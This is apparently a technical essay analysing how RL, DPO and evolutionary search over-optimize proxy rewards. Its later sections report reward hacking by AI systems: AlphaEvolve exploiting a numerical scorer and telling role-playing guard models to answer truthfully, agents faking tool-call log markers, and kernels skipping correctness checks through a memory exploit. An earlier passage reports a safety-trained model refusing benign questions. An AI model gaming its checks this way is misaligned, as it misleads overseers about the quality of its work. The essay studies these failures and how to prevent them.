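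Policy-gradient training favours tricks that work across many questions. Suppose a model must answer 100 questions, and on each it starts by giving the correct answer 10% of the time, a trick answer 10% of the time and wrong answers the remaining 80%. The correct answer and the trick both score 1. Each correct answer has its own logit, but the trick uses the same wording every time and has a single logit shared by all the questions. The trick's logit initially rises 100 times as fast as each correct answer's, because all 100 questions push it up. By the time 90% of outputs score 1, the trick makes up 89% of all outputs and correct answers about 1%. Filtering would have kept the two equally common.

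The same mechanism spreads good habits, such as checking arithmetic, and is why training generalizes at all. Whether it helps depends on whether the real skill or the exploit is more uniform across prompts. Flaws in a reward model are often very uniform. For instance, a bonus for a confident tone applies to almost any question.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, measured how widely a model uses an exploit after RL rewards it. They built six training environments in which the prompt hinted at a wrong answer and the model was rewarded for giving that answer. By the end of RL, the model was following the hint on more than 99% of prompts. The researchers had planted these exploits where the model could easily find them, so we can infer little from the result about how often RL discovers exploits unaided.

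In a less artificial case, Haldar and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model for safety, with a reward model trained on human preferences. The trained model refused to generate fake credit card numbers, as intended, but it also refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. Its average score on tests of usefulness was 21, compared with 29 to 34 for the other methods they tried. The blanket refusal they describe can't be the whole explanation, because a model that refused everything should resist attacks well, and this one had the lowest robustness score of all.

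Evaluation noise harms training much less than repeatable error does, because fresh noise averages out over many updates while repeatable error always pushes an output in the same direction. In the earlier Gaussian example, where quality and error both have variance 1, the tilt at 3.6 nats raises quality by 1.90 if the error is repeatable. If the error is all noise and training averages it away, the tilt raises quality by 2.68 at the same divergence. Best-of-100 scores each output once, so it raises quality by 1.77 in both cases. Noise still has some effect on GRPO because it changes the standard deviation used in the advantage.

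The target and the route also differ in how they treat rare outputs. An output that the model never produces has no direct effect on training, however high its score. The adversarial sentence in Chan's example has a base probability of one in a million, so a run that samples 100,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of sampling it if that probability doesn't change. The exponential tilt gives the same sentence nearly all the probability at moderate values of β. If the sentence does appear in training, GRPO adds some protection, because one outlier in a group of eight can't have an advantage above 2.65.

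The same limit applies to rare correct answers. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse models in which only the last layer learns. If the base model gives the correct answer with probability α, a version of policy gradient can reduce the error to ε using a number of scored outputs roughly proportional to 1/α + 1/ε. If the base model is no better than random guessing, α shrinks exponentially with the length of the answer. With ten choices per token and 20 tokens, α is 10⁻²⁰. In their simulation, correct answers that started with a probability near zero stayed near zero when the reward depended only on the finished answer. Rewarding each correct token solved the problem, because the model could then learn the answer in pieces.

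Training can also build up an exploit gradually, so the exploit's rarity in base outputs offers less protection. Suppose the score rises with a stylistic trait that is normally distributed in base outputs. A value six standard deviations above average appears about once in a billion base outputs. Once training on many milder versions of the trait has raised the average by three standard deviations, that value appears about once in 740 outputs. The model then regularly produces a version that someone grading base outputs would almost certainly never have seen.

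### Training on rewards without information

If the reward is a coin flip, every score has the same calibration value, which is the average quality of base outputs. Conditioning on a high score therefore leaves average quality unchanged, and any improvement from RL must come from something other than selection by score.

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao, Shuyue Stella Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO under several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

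| Reward | Gain in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching an incorrect label | 24.1 |
| Coin flip | 21.4 |
| Answers in the required format | 13.8 |

The uninformative rewards often failed to help models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen already had a useful tendency to reason in code without running it. This tendency appeared in 65% of its answers before training and more than 90% afterwards, even with spurious rewards.

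They attribute the coin-flip gains to clipping. Random advantages average zero for every output, so plain policy-gradient updates should cancel out in the long run. Clipping discards only some updates, which breaks the cancellation and, they argue, favours outputs the model already tends to produce. When they removed the effect of clipping, the coin-flip reward no longer produced a reliable gain.

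*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gives another reason for caution about the size of these gains. It presents evidence that Qwen2.5 had already seen MATH-500 problems, so training may have helped the model recall answers. On newly generated arithmetic problems, which the model can't have memorized, accurate rewards produced steady improvement, but random or incorrect ones did not.

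## Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs only a record of which answer in each pair a judge preferred, while policy-gradient training needs a score for every output the model produces. With unlimited comparisons, DPO would reach the exponential tilt and satisfy the conditioning claim. But real datasets cover a tiny share of the possible answers, and the DPO loss barely constrains the probabilities the model assigns to the rest.

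### Deriving the loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the exponential tilt, π(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z. Here r is the reward that explains the judges' choices. Solving for it gives

r(y) = β ln(π(y)/p(y)) + β ln Z.

The last term cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's, because Z is the same for all answers to one prompt. This matters because Z is an average over every possible answer, which nobody can compute for a language model.

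The Bradley–Terry model of preferences uses only these differences. It assumes that a judge prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)).

If two answers have equal rewards, the judge picks each half the time. An answer wins 73% of the time if its reward is one point higher than the other's, and 95% if it is three points higher.

Let w be the answer that the judge preferred and l the one that lost. Putting the formula for r into the Bradley–Terry model gives the margin

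m = β ln(π(w)/p(w)) − β ln(π(l)/p(l)),

and the predicted probability of the judge's choice is σ(m). DPO minimizes the average of −ln σ(m) over the recorded pairs, which is the usual loss for fitting yes-or-no predictions. Each update pushes w up and l down with a strength proportional to σ(−m). This factor is 0.5 at the start, when every margin is zero, and falls to 0.05 at a margin of 3, so the pairs that the model still ranks wrongly have the most influence. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this factor could make the model degenerate.

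β determines how much the probabilities must change to match a given preference. If judges prefer one answer 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1, and the optimum multiplies the ratio of the two answers' probabilities by 3^(1/β), which is 9 at β = 0.5 and about 59,000 at β = 0.1.

Suppose the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model with reward r, the data contain unlimited comparisons of every pair of answers, and the model can represent any distribution. The loss is then lowest when every predicted preference matches the real one. This requires β ln(π(y)/p(y)) to equal r(y) plus a constant, so the trained model is the base distribution tilted by r, a reweighting that depends only on the score. Because r includes the judges' biases, DPO in this ideal case has the same weakness as any tilt by a flawed score.

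### What counts as the proxy

DPO has no separate reward model, but any trained model has an implicit reward,

r̂(y) = β ln(π(y)/p(y)).

If we take r̂ as the proxy score, the conditioning claim is true of any model, even one that produces only nonsense, because any distribution can be written as the base distribution multiplied by exp(r̂/β). The claim is worth testing only for a score that exists before training, such as the reward r behind the judges' choices.

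The implicit reward also makes overoptimization harder to define. Its average over the trained model's outputs equals β times the KL divergence from the base model. At a fixed β, the average implicit reward therefore rises whenever that divergence grows, whether or not the model's answers improve. A chart of true quality against KL divergence is also a chart of true quality against the average implicit reward.

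### Outputs that nobody compared

Suppose a prompt has four possible outputs, and judges have compared only two of them, A and B. A won three quarters of the comparisons. With β = 0.5, the loss is lowest when A is nine times as likely as B. Both trained models below meet that condition.

| | True quality | Base model | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 40% | 72% | 9% |
| B | 50 | 40% | 8% | 1% |
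| C | 90 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| D | 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% |
| Average quality | | 57 | 63 | 16 |
| DPO loss | | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

A third model that swapped the shares of C and D in Model 2 would have the same loss and an average quality of 79. All three models fit the data equally well. The KL divergence from the base model is 0.29 nats for Model 1 and 1.49 nats for Model 2, but the DPO loss has no separate term for it. The KL penalty affects the loss only through the ratio of A to B.

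*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) proves that when the data contain certain conflicts, infinitely many models minimize the loss while giving probability to answers outside the data. In the simplest example, two answers have each beaten the other once. The loss is equally low whether the model splits its probability between them or gives nearly all of it to a third answer that no judge has seen.

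DPO can go wrong even when the data contain no conflicts. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, analyse data in which judges compared each pair once and no answer appears in two pairs. With only one judgment per pair, a judge who would choose A 75% of the time can look like one who always chooses A, and a wider margin always lowers the loss. The lowest possible loss requires every losing answer's probability to go to zero, but a winning answer can have any probability above zero, even one in a million. Changing β affects how fast training approaches such a solution but doesn't rule it out.

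This proof assumes that every answer has its own adjustable parameter. In a real network, training on a comparison of A and B also affects C and D, which can help or hurt.

### Likelihood displacement

The preferred answer can become less likely during training. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The average log probability of the preferred answers falls even as the loss decreases. Both answers in a pair become less likely, the rejected one faster, and the probability they lose goes to other answers.

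To see how this happens, suppose a small network has a single internal number h, and the strength of each one-word answer is h times a fixed value: +1 for Yes, −1 for No and −2 for Never. It starts out answering No 85% of the time, Never 10% and Yes 5%. Training it to prefer No to Never raises h, because raising h lowers the strength of Never twice as much as that of No. When h has risen by 2, Never is down to 0.4%, as intended, but No is down to 24% and Yes is up to 76%. In a real network, h and the fixed values are long vectors, and training moves h along the difference between the vectors for the two answers. If the two answers are similar, that difference can point towards an answer with the opposite meaning.

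Razin and colleagues observed this in experiments on three language models, training on one prompt at a time with one-word answers. In every run, the preferred word's probability fell by between 0.21 and 0.96 at some point. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer Yes to No, the probability of Yes fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but most of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as a lower-case "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer No to Never, the probability of No fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and Yes was among the words that gained most.

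The main experiment used DPO to train models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two answers per request, and a judge model ranked refusals above compliance. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. For more than 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals, so the models were mostly learning to favor one refusal over another. Filtering the same models' answers to keep only refusals would have produced a refusal every time.

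Razin and colleagues also derived a score to find the pairs responsible. The score is H⁺·H⁻ − ‖H⁺‖², where H⁺ is the sum of the network's internal vectors at each position of the preferred answer and H⁻ is the same sum for the rejected answer. It is high when the network represents the two answers similarly. When they trained on subsets of a public preference dataset, those with higher scores always caused larger drops in the preferred answers' probability. The number of words that differed between the answers did not predict the drops. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the damage. Adding a term that rewards the model for reproducing the preferred answers also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

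But a fall in the preferred answers' probability can be harmless. Developers usually fine-tune the starting model on preferred answers first, so these answers resemble its own samples. The average of ln(π(y)/p(y)) over samples from the starting model p is zero if the model hasn't changed and negative otherwise. Any change should therefore make typical preferred answers less likely, even if it improves the model. Rafailov and colleagues found that quality at first rose as these probabilities fell, and declined only later.

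### How quality changes during training

The same study is the main measurement of overoptimization under DPO. It used three losses, each a function of the margin m:

- DPO uses −ln σ(m), which always decreases as the margin widens.
- IPO (identity preference optimization) uses (m − 1)², which penalizes margins above 1 as well as below it.
- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses max(0, 1 − m), which stops pushing once the margin reaches 1.

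Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using 92,000 pairs of summaries. They trained with each loss at seven values of β to obtain different KL divergences. They measured true quality as the share of 256 held-out posts for which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

With all three losses, win rate first rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from its starting point and began to decline almost immediately. Larger models did better and declined less, and the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. IPO also produced lower KL divergences than the other two losses at the same β, which is consistent with its penalty on wide margins.

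The decline often started within the first pass through the data. With a weak constraint, the largest model reached its best win rate after training on about a quarter of the pairs, then got worse as KL divergence kept rising. Repeated exposure to the same pairs can't explain this, since the model had seen each pair at most once.

To describe the curves, the study borrowed the formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RL,

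R(d) = d · (a − b ln d), where d = √KL,

with win rate in place of the gold reward. The constants a and b depend on the setup, and the peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). This formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d fitted about equally well, however, so the data support a rise and fall in d without singling out the RL formula.

With DPO and SLiC, two training statistics, the loss and the accuracy at ranking the two answers in a pair, had almost no relation to a model's win rate. With IPO there was a weak relation, but only because larger models had both better training statistics and higher win rates.

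Length was one of the features the models exploited. Rafailov and colleagues found that an answer's length alone explained more of its implicit reward in smaller models and in runs that stayed closer to the base model. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but quality still declined, possibly more than without the correction.

A falling win rate alone doesn't show that DPO departs from conditioning, but a small experiment in the same study gives more direct evidence. A network that chose paths through a tree was trained first on three example paths and then on a single comparison between two of them. All three losses moved substantial probability to paths that weren't in the data, and the preferred path often lost probability. Results varied a lot between repeated DPO runs, as expected when many solutions have the same loss.

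### Chi-squared preference optimization

One remedy is to penalize large increases in probability more heavily. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) replaces ln z in the DPO margin with z + ln z, where z = π(y)/p(y) is the factor by which an answer has become more likely. The extra z comes from adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. If an answer's reward is 10β higher than that of an answer whose probability stays the same, DPO makes the higher-reward answer about 22,000 times as likely as before, while the chi-squared version makes it about 9 times as likely.

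Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit of the chi-squared version with an example in which some answers are missing from the data. Suppose a safe answer has a reward of 0.5 and a base probability of 50%. A worthless answer has a probability of 40%, and two rare answers, with rewards of 1 and 0, have 5% each. If a small dataset happens to contain neither rare answer, the fitted reward may swap their values. In that case, DPO at β = 0.1 gives the bad rare answer a probability of 94%, while the safe answer drops from 50% to 6%, even though it won all its informative comparisons on average. The chi-squared version gives the bad rare answer 26% and the safe one 72%. Raising β to 0.5 makes DPO much safer, with 17% for the bad rare answer and 62% for the safe one. But according to Huang and colleagues, no choice of β lets DPO improve as fast as the chi-squared version as the dataset grows and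 the unseen answers become correspondingly rarer.

Their guarantee compares the trained model with any other model π* that one might have wanted. It uses the coverage number C, the average of π*(y)/p(y) over outputs of π*, which is one plus the chi-squared divergence. With a well-chosen β and n pairs, the shortfall in average reward is, with probability 1 − δ, at most a constant times

√(C · ln(N/δ)/n),

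where N is the number of models that training can choose from. A model that always gives an answer with a base probability of one half has C = 2. For an answer with a base probability of one in a thousand, C is 1,000, and the same guarantee requires 500 times as many pairs. The corresponding bound for DPO depends on the worst-covered model in the whole class, even if the model one wants is well covered.

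The guarantee assumes that the judges follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the pairs come from the base model, and that implicit rewards stay within a fixed range. The new loss alone does not control the probability of outputs that nobody compared. In the example with A, B, C and D, it also reaches its minimum when D has a probability of 80%, A has 9% and B has about 1%. The limit on implicit rewards and the sampling assumption, under which D would soon appear in the data, together exclude this case. The bound is also far too loose to give a useful number for a real network. With a billion 16-bit weights, ln N is about 11 billion, while the summarization data contains 92,000 pairs.

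The experimental results are more encouraging than that calculation. Huang and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same summarization task and had GPT-4o judge its summaries.

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate, chi-squared version | Win rate, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
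| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

A small β or a long run harms the chi-squared version's results much less. But both methods do best at the usual setting, in the first row, where the difference between them is within the noise. The same β also constrains the chi-squared version more strongly, and it stayed much closer to the base model. The table therefore shows that the chi-squared version is easier to tune, but gives little reason to expect better results from a well-tuned run.

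### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues bring back the reward model without bringing back reinforcement learning. They first train a reward model on the recorded preferences. They then train the language model so that the gap between two answers' implicit rewards matches the gap between their scores, by minimizing the average of

[(U(y₁) − U(y₂)) − (r̂(y₁) − r̂(y₂))]².

The target gap is finite, so the margin can't grow forever, whereas it can when a judge has compared a pair only once. The method also works on pairs that no judge has seen, because the reward model supplies the scores. If the pairs cover every possible answer, the optimum is the exponential tilt for that reward model. The conditioning claim then holds with the reward model as an explicit proxy, and the proxy's errors carry over to the language model.

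If the developer reuses only the original pairs, outputs outside those pairs remain as unconstrained as before. Fisch and colleagues also test a penalty on KL(p‖π), which is large when the model stops producing things that the base model often produces. In the four-output example, this penalty is 0.41 for Model 1 and 1.86 for Model 2, so it correctly favours Model 1. But Huang and colleagues prove that adding such a penalty to DPO doesn't give it their coverage guarantee for general classes of models, and in the distillation experiments, plain DPO with the penalty did no better than distillation.

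Those experiments tested the effect of length bias in preference data. An oracle reward model labelled pairs of summaries, and Fisch and colleagues selected training sets in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. When the longer summary won half the time or less, every method that used distillation beat both DPO and IPO on the oracle's score. The best method in those cases usually combined five reward models, each trained on data with a different length bias. The test was favourable to this method because the researchers knew which bias to vary. On a dialogue dataset without an added bias, the combined method won 49.7% of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9%.

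### Fresh pairs

A more direct way to deal with uncompared outputs is to collect new comparisons that include them. If Model 2 from the four-output example generated the next round of pairs, about a third of the pairs would compare D with another output. D would lose nearly all of these comparisons, and the next update would lower its probability.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that drawing each batch of pairs from the latest model can make learning much faster. The first batch moves the model closer to its target, so the next batch contains more of the answers that matter and makes the following update more accurate. For a simplified class of models, and leaving out constants, this method reaches an error of ε with about C · ln(1/ε) pairs, where C measures how poorly the starting model covers the target.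 Any method that uses only pairs from the starting model needs about C/ε² in the worst case. For an error of 0.01, the two methods need roughly 5C and 10,000C pairs. The proof requires large enough batches and judges who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. It also covers a specially designed mixture of samples, computed before training, that needs only two rounds.

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Offline DPO trained on answers from the starting model, online DPO generated new answers at every update, and semi-online DPO refreshed the generating model every 5 to 100 updates. An automatic checker labelled the mathematics answers, and a reward model labelled the answers to general instructions.

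| Method | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 57.2–58.9% | 78.7–81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58–59% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58–59% | 75.2% |

Most of the benefit came from refreshing the model at all. On mathematics, refreshing it every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing it at every update. Online DPO also did about as well as GRPO there, so the age of the answers mattered more than the choice between a preference loss and a policy gradient. The much larger gap on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, is harder to interpret as a difference in true quality, because a GPT-4 model judged the answers and may share some of the reward model's preferences.

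Offline training is still attractive when new attempts are expensive. *OffSeeker* (2026) uses it to train research agents, pairing the two best and two worst attempts at each task to build a dataset of about 21,000 pairs. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges evidence that online training often gives better results, but argues that better offline losses are still worth developing.

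Fresh answers don't prevent likelihood displacement on their own. In the refusal experiment, both answers in each pair came from the model that was about to be trained, and displacement occurred because they were so alike. As a model becomes more consistent, the answers in each new pair may also become more alike, so developers still have to check that they differ in the way that matters. Frequent refreshes also require a judge that can label thousands of answers during training, usually a reward model with repeatable errors of its own.

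## Evolutionary search

Online DPO draws fresh answers from the latest model. Evolutionary search applies the same idea to anything a computer can copy and alter, such as a program, a prompt or a set of model weights. In each generation, a selection step sets how many copies each candidate gets, and a variation step alters the copies. The conditioning claim holds for selection alone but not with variation, because after enough alterations the population consists of things that the base distribution almost never produces.

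### Selection without variation

One common rule keeps the top fraction of the population, which is a threshold on rank, as in a quantilizer. Another copies each candidate in proportion to its fitness, meaning its proxy score or some increasing function of it. If a candidate has a share x of the population and a fitness of f, its share in the next generation is

x · f / f̄,

where f̄ is the population's average fitness. Biologists call this the replicator equation.

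In the earlier example with scores of 1, 2 and 3, using the score as fitness changes their shares of the population from 50%, 30% and 20% to about 29%, 35% and 35% in one generation. Average quality rises from 52 to 58. After five generations, 83% of the population scores 3 and average quality is 68. Each generation multiplies the distribution by fitness f, so k generations multiply the base distribution by fᵏ, which depends only on the score. If fitness is exp(ηU), the result is the exponential tilt with β = 1/(kη), as with natural policy gradient.

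Bayes' rule has the same form as the discrete-time replicator equation. A candidate's share corresponds to the prior probability of a hypothesis, and its fitness corresponds to the likelihood of the evidence under that hypothesis. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) compares the two formulas side by side. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) shows that, in continuous time, the logarithm of a candidate's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the average fitness.

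Researchers disagree about how much the analogy between natural selection and Bayesian updating means. Campbell (2016), in *Universal Darwinism as a process of Bayesian inference*, concludes that natural selection is a process of Bayesian inference. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) shows only that Bayesian updating follows the replicator equation. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) argues that the converse does not follow, since many systems grow in proportion to something without inferring anything. *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change* (2012) finds little in the analogy beyond matching labels.

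The shared formula is enough to predict the quality of selected outputs under two conditions. One is that a candidate's fitness depends on the rest of the population only through its rank, if at all. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) treats Bayesian inference as a special case of the replicator equation because, in general, fitness can depend on the whole population. This dependence matters when the search protects variety. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a search policy that picks one of five programming strategies and then extends the best program of that kind, so two programs with equal scores can leave very different numbers of descendants.

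The other condition is an infinite population. Suppose A and B have equal scores and A is three times as common. In a finite population, random variation in the number of copies eventually eliminates one of them, and A survives in 75% of runs. The average over many runs agrees with conditioning, but no single run keeps the 3 to 1 ratio. Selection without variation also can't produce new outputs. If a population starts as 1,000 base outputs with repeatable scores, selection can at most find the best of them, which best-of-n does in one step.

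### What the next generation inherits

The Price equation gives an exact account of a generation that includes both steps. Let w be the number of copies that a candidate leaves, w̄ its average, z any measurable trait, and Δz the average difference between a candidate's copies and the candidate itself. Then

change in average z = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E[w·Δz]/w̄.

The covariance term is the effect of selection, and the other term is the effect of variation. The equation holds for any trait, so we can apply it separately to true quality and to proxy error. Suppose a population has four programs:

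| Program | Quality V | Error X | Score U | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| B | 50 | 5 | 55 | 1 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 60 | 1 |
| D | 70 | 15 | 85 | 2 |
| Average | 55 | 5 | 60 | 1 |

Selection raises average quality by 7.5 and average error by 3.75, so two thirds of the gain in score is real. Suppose mutation then lowers the average copy's quality by 3 points, because most changes break something, and raises its error by 1. Over the whole generation, quality rises by 4.5 and error by 4.75, so slightly less than half of the gain is real. A calibration curve can predict the effect of selection when the number of copies depends only on the score, but it can't predict the effect of mutation.

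Animal breeders use a simpler formula, the breeder's equation:

R = h² · S.

The selection differential S is how much the chosen parents exceed the population average, and the response R is how much their offspring exceed it. Heritability, h², is the share of the variation that offspring inherit. If a farmer breeds from sheep whose fleeces are 1 kg heavier than average and heritability is 0.4, the lambs will grow fleeces about 0.4 kg heavier than average. The other 0.6 kg came from things like good pasture, which the lambs don't inherit.

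Noise in a test can raise a program's score, but its descendants don't inherit that gain, just as an animal's offspring don't inherit the gains it made from good pasture. If all of the proxy error is noise, heritability is Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)), where V is true quality and X is proxy error, which equals the quality share in the Gaussian case. But descendants do inherit a program's repeatable errors along with its code. If all of the error is repeatable, heritability is 1, and the offspring score as well as their parents and retain all of the error.

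Suppose quality has a variance of 1, and repeatable error and noise each have a variance of 0.5. In each generation, the search keeps the top tenth, and mutation restores the same independent spread without changing the averages.

| Generations of selection | Quality of the selected programs | Repeatable error | Noise in their latest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 3.1 | 0.6 |
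| 10 | 12.4 | 6.2 | 0.6 |

Noise inflates each generation's scores by the same amount but doesn't carry over to the next, while quality and repeatable error both accumulate. In this example, quality always makes up two thirds of the inherited gain.

That proportion will probably get worse in practice, because real improvements run out. Once every program in the population uses a good algorithm, little variation in quality remains to select. If the variance of quality falls to 0.1 and the other variances stay the same, each further generation adds 0.17 points of quality and 0.84 points of repeatable error.

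### The lucky champion

Noise can still do lasting damage if the search never rescores candidates. Many searches keep the highest-scoring candidate so far, along with its recorded score, and replace it only when a new candidate scores higher.

Suppose 100 equally good programs are each scored once, with noise of standard deviation 1. The top score will be about 2.5 points too high. A new program that is truly one point better then has only a 7% chance of beating it. After 10,000 evaluations of equally good programs, the top score is about 3.9 points too high, so the best score so far can rise steadily even though the programs are not getting better.

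Rescoring the champion alongside each challenger removes this bias. A program that is one point better than its rival wins 76% of the time when each gets one fresh score, and 99.8% of the time when each gets the average of 16.

Srikanth and colleagues faced this problem in AIDE², a system in which an AI research agent rewrites its own code and keeps a new version only if it scores higher than the current one. They warn that one false acceptance can derail the rest of the search, because later steps edit the accepted version. They ran each grading task several times and averaged the results. One of the evolved agents also penalized candidates for their distance from the median of the leading ones, a rule meant to avoid lucky high scores. The penalty never changed the agent's choice, because it left the candidates in the same order.

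### Reaching what the base distribution almost never produces

If the base distribution picks each bit of a 50-bit output at random and the score is the number of ones, the best of 10,000 independent samples has about 38 ones. A string of 50 ones appears about once in 1.1 quadrillion samples.

An evolutionary search starts from a string with 25 ones, flips one randomly chosen bit at a time, and keeps the change if the score rises. It reaches 50 ones after about 190 evaluations on average. Its final output is 34.7 nats from the base distribution, compared with 8.2 nats for best-of-10,000.

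Suppose also that any string with at least 45 ones has a serious hidden fault. Only about two base outputs in a billion have that many, so an expert who graded a million base outputs would almost certainly see none of them. The search reaches 45 ones after about 77 evaluations. The calibration curve might rise smoothly over every score the expert saw and still be useless for judging the search's results.

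The search gets this far because each additional 1 in the string raises the score. If only the complete string raised it, flipping bits would be no faster than drawing random strings. Evolution can therefore build up to a proxy error when each step toward it raises the score, but it has no advantage over random sampling in finding an isolated error, like the adversarial sentence in Chan's example.

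Recombination also helps the search find programs that the base model would rarely produce. If two helpful changes each appear independently in one base output in 1,000, both appear together in about one in a million. But if selection has already found one program with each change, and every child inherits each change or its absence from a randomly chosen parent, one child in four will have both. Recombination can combine two halves of an exploit just as easily.

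When a language model writes the mutations, the outputs are still technically possible under the base distribution. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a language model normally gives every finite text some probability, so the useful distinction is between outputs that ordinary sampling can find in practice and those it can't.

However, greater reach doesn't always mean more exploitation, because a search can find a common flaw without going far. Wahi calculates an example with five possible outputs in which the most common one is worthless but gets the highest proxy score. Even a method restricted to one simple kind of change raises the proxy score from 0.75 to 0.87 while lowering true quality from 0.31 to 0.04.

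Selection still acts as a filter within each generation. A developer could grade a sample from each new population and use the grades to predict the next selection step. The prediction would apply to the survivors but not to their mutated offspring, so the developer would have to keep grading throughout the search.

### Exploits in evolved programs

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to modify the better-scoring programs in a population and scores the results automatically. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried it on 67 mathematical problems. They mostly evolved programs that search for a solution within a time limit, so one call to the language model can produce a program that tests millions of candidates.

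This reach was an advantage when the scoring was sound. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres that touch a central sphere of the same size in 11 dimensions without overlapping, one more than the previous record. Floating-point arithmetic can't confirm such an arrangement exactly, but Georgiev and colleagues proved that an exact solution exists if the numerical error is small enough.

Georgiev and colleagues also report a "cheating phenomenon". In one of their earliest experiments, AlphaEvolve had to propose a function that kept a certain integral large, and the scoring code estimated the integral numerically. The search always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited the estimation method. Impossibly high scores revealed the problem. The researchers suggest allowing only step functions with fixed step sizes, an approach that improved the known bounds on related problems.

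In another experiment, evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could ask simple questions of a cheap language model that knew it. Some phrasings made the model mention the function in its answer, and the best programs came to specialize in triggering this quickly. Restricting the answers to "yes" and "no" prevented this, though the cheap model still gave many wrong answers.

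In one logic puzzle, cheap language models played three guards, some of whom had to lie, and a program earned money by questioning them and opening the right door. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it averaged only $83 because the guards misunderstood the questions, so the score underrated it. Clearer wording raised the average to $94. AlphaEvolve then produced programs that told the guards to drop their roles and answer truthfully, which won the full $110 without solving the puzzle.

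Selection can also exploit gaps in the test cases without producing anything that looks like cheating. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Georgiev and colleagues asked for a method that works for any grid size but scored programs only on sizes that are perfect squares. The resulting program was optimal for those sizes and inconsistent for others.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes coding agents that evolve by modifying their own code. One experiment tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used a tool. The researchers inserted markers in the log for each real tool call and penalized agents that wrote the markers themselves. One agent scored highly without solving the problem. This happened more often when agents could see the checking code, but it still sometimes happened when the code was hidden.

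Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer evolved kernels, small programs that run on graphics processors. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times, but outside analysts failed to reproduce them. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's later admission that the system had found a memory exploit that sometimes let it avoid the correctness check.

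Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* explains that a kernel that does nothing may pass if the test reads its output from memory that still contains a correct answer. Such a kernel will also appear extremely fast. *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025) found kernels that passed an existing benchmark's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120 times, and offers a stricter set of tests.

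The fastest kernels in the AI CUDA Engineer's archive of about 30,000 are the most likely to be fake, so later users of the archive had to check them for cheating. For each of 59 problems, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents* (2026) took the fastest kernel that had passed and reviewed it for cheating, moving to the next fastest whenever one failed the review.

### Evolving a prompt

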